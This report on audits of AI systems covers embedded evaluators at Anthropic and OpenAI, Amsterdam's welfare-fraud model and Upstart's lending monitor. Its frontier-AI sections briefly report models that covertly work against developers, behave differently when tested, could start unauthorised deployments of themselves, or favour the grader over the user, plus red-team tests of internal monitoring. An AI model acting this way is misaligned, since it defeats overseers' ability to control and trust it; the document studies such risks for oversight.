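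Google restricted the service to a defined set of celebrities, let them opt out and sold it only to customers it had approved. It credited BSR with helping to shape the product and its policies. These restrictions on the service are easier to verify later than a reweighted dataset, because an outsider could read the terms of service or try to buy access.

The public saw only an executive summary of the assessment, published in October 2019. It set out the main risks and recommendations without the evidence an outsider would need to check them. Readers also cannot tell which restrictions Google would have adopted without the assessment. But as a hired, and therefore internal, auditor, BSR had access to the product that no journalist could have had.

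### Why a test just before release can come too late

The largest AI developers now also let outsiders test their general-purpose models before release. These tests are ex ante, but often happen when training is nearly over. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often received only the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this access is inadequate.

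First, a company's own staff may use a model long before anyone else does. During that time, a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend could do damage, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Second, safety depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, and an evaluator with access only to the model cannot find out whether the company monitors every place it runs. Third, models can recognise a test and may behave differently because of it.

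Apollo wants to do this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But an inspection of several companies in early 2026 supports the first point. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves, although not ones that would have been hard to shut down. An outsider with access only to released products would have been unlikely to discover this.

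Internal use also blurs the three categories of audit. An audit during this period is ex ante for the public, but the company's staff already use the model, and engineers can revise it and return it to the same users. An audit of that process is closer to the in media res audit of the loan model during its trial in a few branches.

### The proposal for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for deeper inspection. It proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. The audits would examine whole companies as well as individual models, including how the companies use models internally, protect their secrets and make decisions about safety. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and the non-profit research lab Transluce, all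 of which have since become assessors of this kind.

The authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier models, meaning those at most a year behind the state of the art. Level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the company.

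At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. This is hard because an auditor can read a thousand documents without knowing whether the company withheld an important one. According to the proposal that defines the levels, neither level 3 nor level 4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Even the most thorough existing audits therefore depend partly on the company's honesty. The levels also haven't been used enough to show whether different auditors would grade the same audit alike.

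The authors also base the timing of checks on how fast things change. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors can study them in depth periodically. A new release or a serious incident should trigger a review. Automated tools should monitor whatever can change from day to day, such as how a model responds to requests from other software, or whether somebody has altered its settings.

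The auditor would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them stopped being true. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a company's monitoring software catches nearly every attempt by a model to hide its actions. She assumes that the company is using version 7 of the model and that all of the model's work passes through the monitor. If the company switches to version 8 in April, her finding lapses, even though the report is only a month old. The monitor might work just as well on version 8, but she has to check. Yearly audits of hiring software under New York City's law have the same problem.

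This approach would remove the need to choose between one early audit and one late audit. It would also be expensive, and it depends on the auditor learning of every relevant change. An outsider would not know about version 8 until the company announced it.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's. They were to check that Anthropic kept its safety promises and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

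According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access lets embedded evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to the staff. These opportunities largely disappear once development ends. An ex post auditor can read any minutes kept of a meeting, but she can't ask questions during it.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR publishes its own risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however,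 require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

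METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

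The range is so wide that readers would want to see the evidence behind METR's central figure, but much of it is missing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but cannot check the redacted evidence.

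In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement agreed with Anthropic's best estimate but gave little idea of how close that estimate was to two, a criticism that an auditor limited to public documents could not have made.

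METR criticised Anthropic's risk reporting before it had staff resident at the company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in a way that led to catastrophe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees because its models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It published this original review alongside an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. The review was ex post for Opus 4.6, which was already in public use, but Anthropic could apply the criticism to its next report.

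METR's work on research speed is less clearly an audit in the sense used here, because it examined a company's rate of progress and not a particular AI system. It did test one of Anthropic's claims, so it fits the broader definition used by Brundage and colleagues. METR itself wrote in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

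### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the assessment.

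| Assessor | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, during training, tests and internal use | Two reports, with limits on material from staff conversations |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study of its monitors is planned | Subject to OpenAI's rules on redaction and delay |
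| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research has the widest view of development. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining control and that models have not attempted this during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of its changes to training.

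An auditor can learn more from several checkpoints than from the final model alone. Suppose the final model deceives its testers in 6% of trials. An auditor who has only that version cannot tell whether training caused the deception or reduced it. If an early checkpoint deceived them in 1% of trials and a later one in 4%, she has reason to suspect the training and can ask what changed between the two. In earlier work, Apollo and OpenAI tracked a different problem through training and showed that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what the user asked for.

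METR will study a single training run but can set its own priorities within it. It may sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire's role is harder to describe as auditing because its researchers will help OpenAI debug training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. The first condition that Birhane and colleagues set for an audit is that auditors are separate from the engineers who built the model, and this separation is no longer clear when auditors help to repair the model.

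Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. The six-week pilot was due to start in early December 2026. Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They may also read selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

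Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI could still fix these models' flaws before release, so the earliest evidence will be the least public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has some authority over the company and could act before release, but outsiders won't be able to check whether it did.

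Another restriction is that Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo would need to find that gap in the records or get OpenAI to confirm it. The rule guards against publishing gossip or misunderstandings, but it also makes it harder to report facts that nobody wrote down. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may still say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

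The four pilots are too new to have produced findings, but two earlier tests give some idea of what they might find. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week test at Anthropic, published in March, had also found several. Both tests examined safeguards inside the companies that an outsider testing a finished product would not normally reach.

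OpenAI's programme falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to evaluators in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but he also considers Altman's commitment unmet. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

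### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units companies use to meter model use. METR has other funding, including commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

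In a different arrangement, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial independence from the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but the team that does the evaluations might find it harder to risk losing the client.

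An assessor that refuses payment may still lack independence in other respects. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

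This last objection is the hardest to answer. METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic in public, which is some evidence that it is not too close to the company. But that willingness does not guarantee METR continued access. An AI company that hosts assessors voluntarily can decline to renew the arrangement, or offer less access next time, without breaking any law, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors because it dislikes their report. The assessors know this when they decide how strongly to word a finding. The US lender Upstart, by contrast, accepted a monitor under an agreement with civil rights groups, which gave someone other than the company a say in the arrangement.

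METR, Apollo and Transluce are internal auditors under the contract-based definition used here, because they work under agreements with the companies, whether or not they are paid. They have early access that journalists and most academics lack, but they also have some of an internal auditor's dependence on the company.

### The case for keeping some things secret

The companies have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic says that some details of its safety work could help malicious users, and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. It said its redactions in the November report were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This also has some safety justification. If METR is worried that AI research is accelerating, publishing how Anthropic accelerated its own might make the problem worse.

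Outsiders can sometimes judge whether a company is abusing this argument. When Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks in 2025, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions justified on balance. Assessors can also become targets. In 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and later probed its systems for a way in. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near misses and spent more on security. A company that gives six outsiders access to its plans has to trust their employer's security as well as their discretion.

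The assessors have negotiated some protection in return. OpenAI may not demand that Apollo cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to the board's committee. OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, two of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommended. These terms make it harder for a company to conceal that it has withheld information. But they don't let assessors publish the missing evidence, so readers still have to decide how far to trust the assessors' judgement.

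Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards. At present, companies and assessors negotiate terms case by case. METR's redaction rights at Anthropic differ from Transluce's at OpenAI, which makes it difficult to compare the two companies from the resulting reports.

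### Illinois makes audits compulsory from 2028

An Illinois law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Those developers will no longer be able to skip a year because the previous audit reflected badly on them. The law firm Morrison Foerster says SB 315 is the first US state law to require such audits.

A yearly audit suits the parts of a company that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and whether staff follow the safety rules, but it suits models less well. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. At that pace, a company could train, release and replace a model between two annual audits. An auditor who arrived afterwards would depend on the checkpoints, test results and decision records the company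 had kept, unless somebody with early access had already examined them.

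## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: an audit during a limited trial

Amsterdam kept detailed development records for Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model it built to select welfare applications for further investigation. The records cover the first bias tests, an attempt to correct the bias, and a live trial in 2023, after which the city abandoned the project. In 2025 journalists published an analysis based on these records.

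### A model to screen applications

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to the enforcement department. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a feature that MIT Technology Review produced with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

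Work on Smart Check began in 2019. The model was meant to take over the caseworker's first look at each application, and the city hoped it would refer fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of them. In one document, the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back.

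The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. In the resulting scandal, nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a scorecard that treated an applicant's gender, education, neighbourhood and children as risk factors.

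Smart Check used 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns how each data point, alone or combined with another, affects the risk and adds up the effects. Staff could therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, had contributed to the score. To tell whether the model wrongly flagged one group more often than another, however, the city also needed to know how the investigations turned out.

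According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, after the model flagged an application, one enforcement officer would check whether it deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and an employee of another department would make the decision.

### Approval from experts, opposition from welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on human rights and privacy, and used a framework from the Netherlands' national auditor.

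The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 members including welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in late 2021 and advised the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

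In response, the developers dropped age and some other variables but continued with the project. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, presents this as meaningful participation. The council did change the model's inputs, but it mainly objected to building the model at all, and changing the variables could not address that objection.

Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences who advised the city, said that correcting the model's bias against migrants as a whole could leave it biased against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain parts of the city, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The city's guide for developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), also warned against relying on technical solutions alone. Elected councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to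 start the trial.

### What the first tests found

In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained results for the first model and used them to calculate four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
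|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those not worth investigating who were flagged anyway (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of these measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the false discovery rate suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that each group should bear an equal share of that harm. By this measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.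 It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city needed this comparison to know whether the model would reduce or increase bias.

### Reweighting fixes one gap

To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data with a method like the one described earlier for a fraud check. Among past cases staff had judged worth investigating, the developers gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse for the other cases.

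In the tests that followed, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal testing also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed closer review. Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, saw the results as a reason to continue.

But the developers had tried to correct only the gaps related to nationality. The model still wrongly flagged more men than women. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

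Different base rates help explain why the measures conflict. The figures in the table imply that staff had judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in that data worth investigating. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of the remaining applicants in each group. Its false positive rate is the same for both groups, so it is fair by that measure. But it wrongly flags 159 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants (30% of 530) and 120 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants (30% of 400), which makes it unfair to Dutch applicants by the city's chosen measure.

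When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot be unbiased by every definition at once, but a poor model can sometimes be made less biased by several of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in saying that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

### The live trial

The city then tried the model on new applicants, who could now face a real investigation if it flagged them. Openresearch.amsterdam says the trial ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says the model screened all incoming applications from June to August. Staff may have phased the model in, since the MIT Technology Review feature describes an early stage in which a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in all.

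The model performed worse in the trial than in the tests, and its bias changed direction. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more applicants than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention.

| Process | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
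| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in live trial | Dutch | Women |

Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The reporters also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city said that its own bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

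The city describes the model more favourably. It says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has the stronger case on performance because it published its data and code, whereas the city's summary gives no figures. Both accounts agree that the city could not show that the model did not discriminate, which was the deciding point.

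De Zwart recommended ending the project in early November 2023. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a trial of an algorithm with "enormous bias". Several staff members had wanted to continue testing, and de Koning suggested another 12 months. The council endorsed the alderman's decision the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

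The city's own tests probably do not count as an audit in the sense used here, because its analysts were testing a model their colleagues had built. De Zwart was more clearly separate from the developers and followed the project while they were still changing the model, so his advice is the closest thing in this case to an in media res audit.

### Why the earlier tests missed the problems

The excess of flags is the easiest result to explain. The training data came from past investigations, and staff had labelled more than half of those cases worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The same invented model catches 70% of the applications worth investigating and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. In a test set of 1,000 applications, half of them worth investigating, it makes 350 correct flags and 150 wrong ones. If only 70 of the 1,000 are worth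 investigating, it makes 49 correct flags and 279 wrong ones, so most of its flags are mistakes.

Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for live use and that the city could easily have raised it. The evidence therefore suggests that the training cases differed from ordinary applicants. Amsterdam's applicants may also have changed between the tests and the trial, since the test applications were more than a year old by the summer of 2023, but the evidence doesn't show this, and nobody has published a comparison of the two groups.

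A threshold that is too low flags too many people, but it doesn't obviously explain why the bias reversed and fell on women and Dutch nationals. Overcorrection might explain the reversal by nationality, because the developers had reweighted the data in favour of non-Western applicants. It is less convincing for the reversal by sex, because the developers had not tried to correct that bias and the reweighted model was still wrongly flagging more men shortly before the trial.

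Chance may have played a part. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 82 men and 100 women, a difference of 22%. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear in about one trial in six. With 160 men and 195 women wrongly flagged, the difference would still be 22%, but chance would produce a gap at least that large in only about one trial in 28. Small numbers are therefore a plausible explanation, particularly for smaller groups, and would fit the city's description of its analysis as inconclusive. The reversals for sex and nationality involve the same applicants, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence against chance.

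The labels were a problem from the start. The city acknowledged that judging whether a case was "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective, so the model was learning to predict what staff thought as well as who had broken the rules. The data also left out people nobody had investigated. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem and notes that most methods for training fair models don't adjust for it.

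Selective labels could explain why the first model's bias was the opposite of the caseworkers'. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, caseworkers investigate 100 of the Dutch applicants, often on weak grounds, and find problems in 47 cases. They investigate 80 of the non-Dutch applicants, on stronger grounds, and find problems in 48. The two groups have almost the same number of known problems, and the caseworkers have wrongly investigated more Dutch people. But among the investigated cases, the problem rate is 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so a model trained only on those cases may learn to treat non-Dutch applicants as riskier.

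This fits the published figures, but nobody has shown that it happened. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that faulty labels made models less fair when they exaggerated fraud in the disadvantaged group, and fairer when they understated it. Amsterdam could not tell which kind of error its labels contained without investigating a random sample of applicants, including people who had aroused no suspicion.

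Labels can't easily explain why the model passed the tests and then failed the trial, because both relied on staff judgements. The tests may have lacked some of those judgements. Staff had reinvestigated applications that the first model flagged. If the city reused those results to test the reweighted model, it would have had no reinvestigation results for applications that only the new version flagged. Alternatively, staff may have judged cases differently once their decisions affected real people. Lighthouse Reports does not settle on a cause for the reversal, and the evidence doesn't justify choosing one.

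### How journalists audited an abandoned model

Lighthouse Reports had asked Amsterdam for its code and documents in early 2023, before the trial. Amsterdam complied immediately, whereas obtaining similar material elsewhere had taken the reporters more than a year. They eventually had several versions of the model and extensive documentation, which let them construct an imaginary applicant and see how the model would score that person.

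To look for bias, however, the reporters needed to know how the model had scored real people, and data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back counts of correct and incorrect flags for eight demographic groupings. The counts covered the training and test data, the applications from 2021 and 2022, and the live trial, with results for the model before and after reweighting.

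The reporters conducted this ex post audit as outsiders, without a contract but with the city's active participation. They could examine the reweighting because the city had kept both versions of the model and the data to test them on. With only the decisions from the live trial, they would have seen a bias against women and Dutch nationals, but not the opposite bias in the earlier version.

One weakness of the arrangement was that the reporters had to trust the city's figures, although they saw no sign of tampering and the results largely matched confidential internal reports. City staff also could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall findings were the same, but an auditor would need better records to settle a close case. The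 eight groupings also did not include combinations, so the reporters could not test de Zwart's warning about migrant women.

Even so, this kind of remote testing could let outsiders audit other public systems without exposing personal data, if the organisation cooperates and has something to test. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

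### Did the process work?

One argument for the trial is that the city tested the model on a limited scale, found it biased and ineffective, and stopped before it could affect many more people. The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen argues that finding a workable solution takes trial and error, and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that cancelling it meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. The city's 2024 draft letter to councillors listed existing precautions, such as having a second person check each decision, but had only a placeholder for a reference to the Smart Check analysis.

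De Zwart, a critic of the project, says the city used everything in the responsible-AI toolkit to pursue "fundamentally a bad idea". Abeba Birhane, who led the 2024 survey of AI audits, similarly cited Smart Check in a July 2025 talk as a system whose developers followed best practice and still had to stop (summarised in Digital Watch's *AI for social good*, 2025).

The trial worked as a test, revealing within months what two years of consultation and bias checks had not, but it subjected some applicants to needless investigations. Cancelling the model required an elected official to overrule staff who wanted more time. The critics are right that reweighting did not make the model fair in live use. The city never tried a higher threshold and another round of corrections, so it is unknown whether they would have. Even if they had worked, the Participation Council's objection would have stood,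 because it concerned whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all.

### What the city did next

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still says the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do. Both claims date from before the trial, so an auditor who relied on the public register would get the wrong impression of how the model performed.

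Rotterdam also looked into building an improved model to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. It concluded that this was not currently possible within its policy, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *reexamining benefit recipients* entry.

Amsterdam still uses algorithms for other kinds of support. Since July 2025, it has had a tool that identifies qualifying requests for municipal tax relief, and a member of staff makes the final decision, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry. De Zwart had suggested a more ambitious algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

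Independent audits of public systems in live use remain uncommon. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines a public employment agency's system using five years of real decisions. It notes that there is still little evidence of how such systems behave inside the organisations that use them. Because its data cover five years, compared with the few months of Amsterdam's trial, it could also examine how disparities changed over time.

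## Upstart's lending model: an outside monitor during continuing development

Upstart, a US company whose software prices and approves consumer loans for banks, kept lending and changing its model while outsiders examined it. Amsterdam, by contrast, could end its trial and study the results before deciding what to do. In 2021 Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending. Because the model kept changing, the outsiders' audit was ex post for one version and ex ante for the next. It was not strictly in media res, because Upstart never limited the new versions to a small trial.

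### Three price quotes and a dispute

Upstart launched its platform in 2014 to lend to people with short credit histories. Because ordinary credit scores serve these borrowers badly, its model used other facts about them, including where they had studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), a US campaign group, tested the effect of a borrower's university from outside the company. It requested quotes on Upstart's website for a 24-year-old New Yorker refinancing $30,000 of student loans, and changed only the university. The New York University graduate would have paid $3,499 less over the life of the loan than a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, and $1,724 less than a graduate of New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students.

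Upstart objected that the SBPC had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, using one person's credit report, and that both the report and the model had changed in that time. Even by Upstart's account, these changes explained only about half of the price differences. The SBPC replied that any relevant change in the credit score fell outside the period it had used. Relman Colfax, the law firm that later became the monitor, describes the exchange without taking sides in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports with that title. The dispute shows a weakness of black-box tests, since the tester cannot stop the company from updating the model between queries.

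Several senators then asked Upstart how it used education data. Upstart said it sorted universities into groups, mainly by their students' average admission-test scores. The eight groups contained about 2,700 universities, and more than 95% of the historically Black ones were in the bottom half. The SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a racial-justice organisation, argued that sorting universities by test scores brought racial gaps in those scores into lending.

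Upstart dropped the test scores and grouped universities by their graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the figures for universities where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a university earn 10% more than the average for similar universities, the model treats it like any other university whose graduates earn 10% above average. The monitor examined the model only after these changes and did not measure their effect.

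### What the monitor could see and publish

The three organisations signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) on 1 December 2020. It required Upstart to hire Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as a neutral monitor and pay its costs, up to $1.75 million. The fee could not depend on the findings, and Upstart could not dismiss the firm without good cause. Relman Colfax brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and the statistician Bernard Siskin. The monitor was an internal auditor under the contract-based definition, but two of Upstart's critics had agreed to the appointment and could comment on the monitor's methods and drafts.

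Upstart had to supply data on individual loans and whatever else the tests required. It could withhold source code and details of its algorithms unless the monitor considered them reasonably necessary. In practice, the monitor's team worked on a copy of the model and planned to retrain promising alternatives inside Upstart's systems to confirm the results.

The monitor had the final say over the text of its reports but could not publish Upstart's specific test results or commercially sensitive information, so the public versions omit many of the figures readers would most want.

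Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, LDF and the SBPC promised not to sue it over the model under fair-lending law while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the two organizations could end the agreement and sue. But nobody could ask a court to make Upstart comply with the agreement.

Relman Colfax planned seven more public reports by October 2023. It published three, in November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

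### Could the inputs stand in for race?

US law prohibits lenders from using a credit model that includes race or a variable useful only or mainly because it indicates race. The monitor therefore tested whether Upstart's inputs could predict which group a person belonged to.

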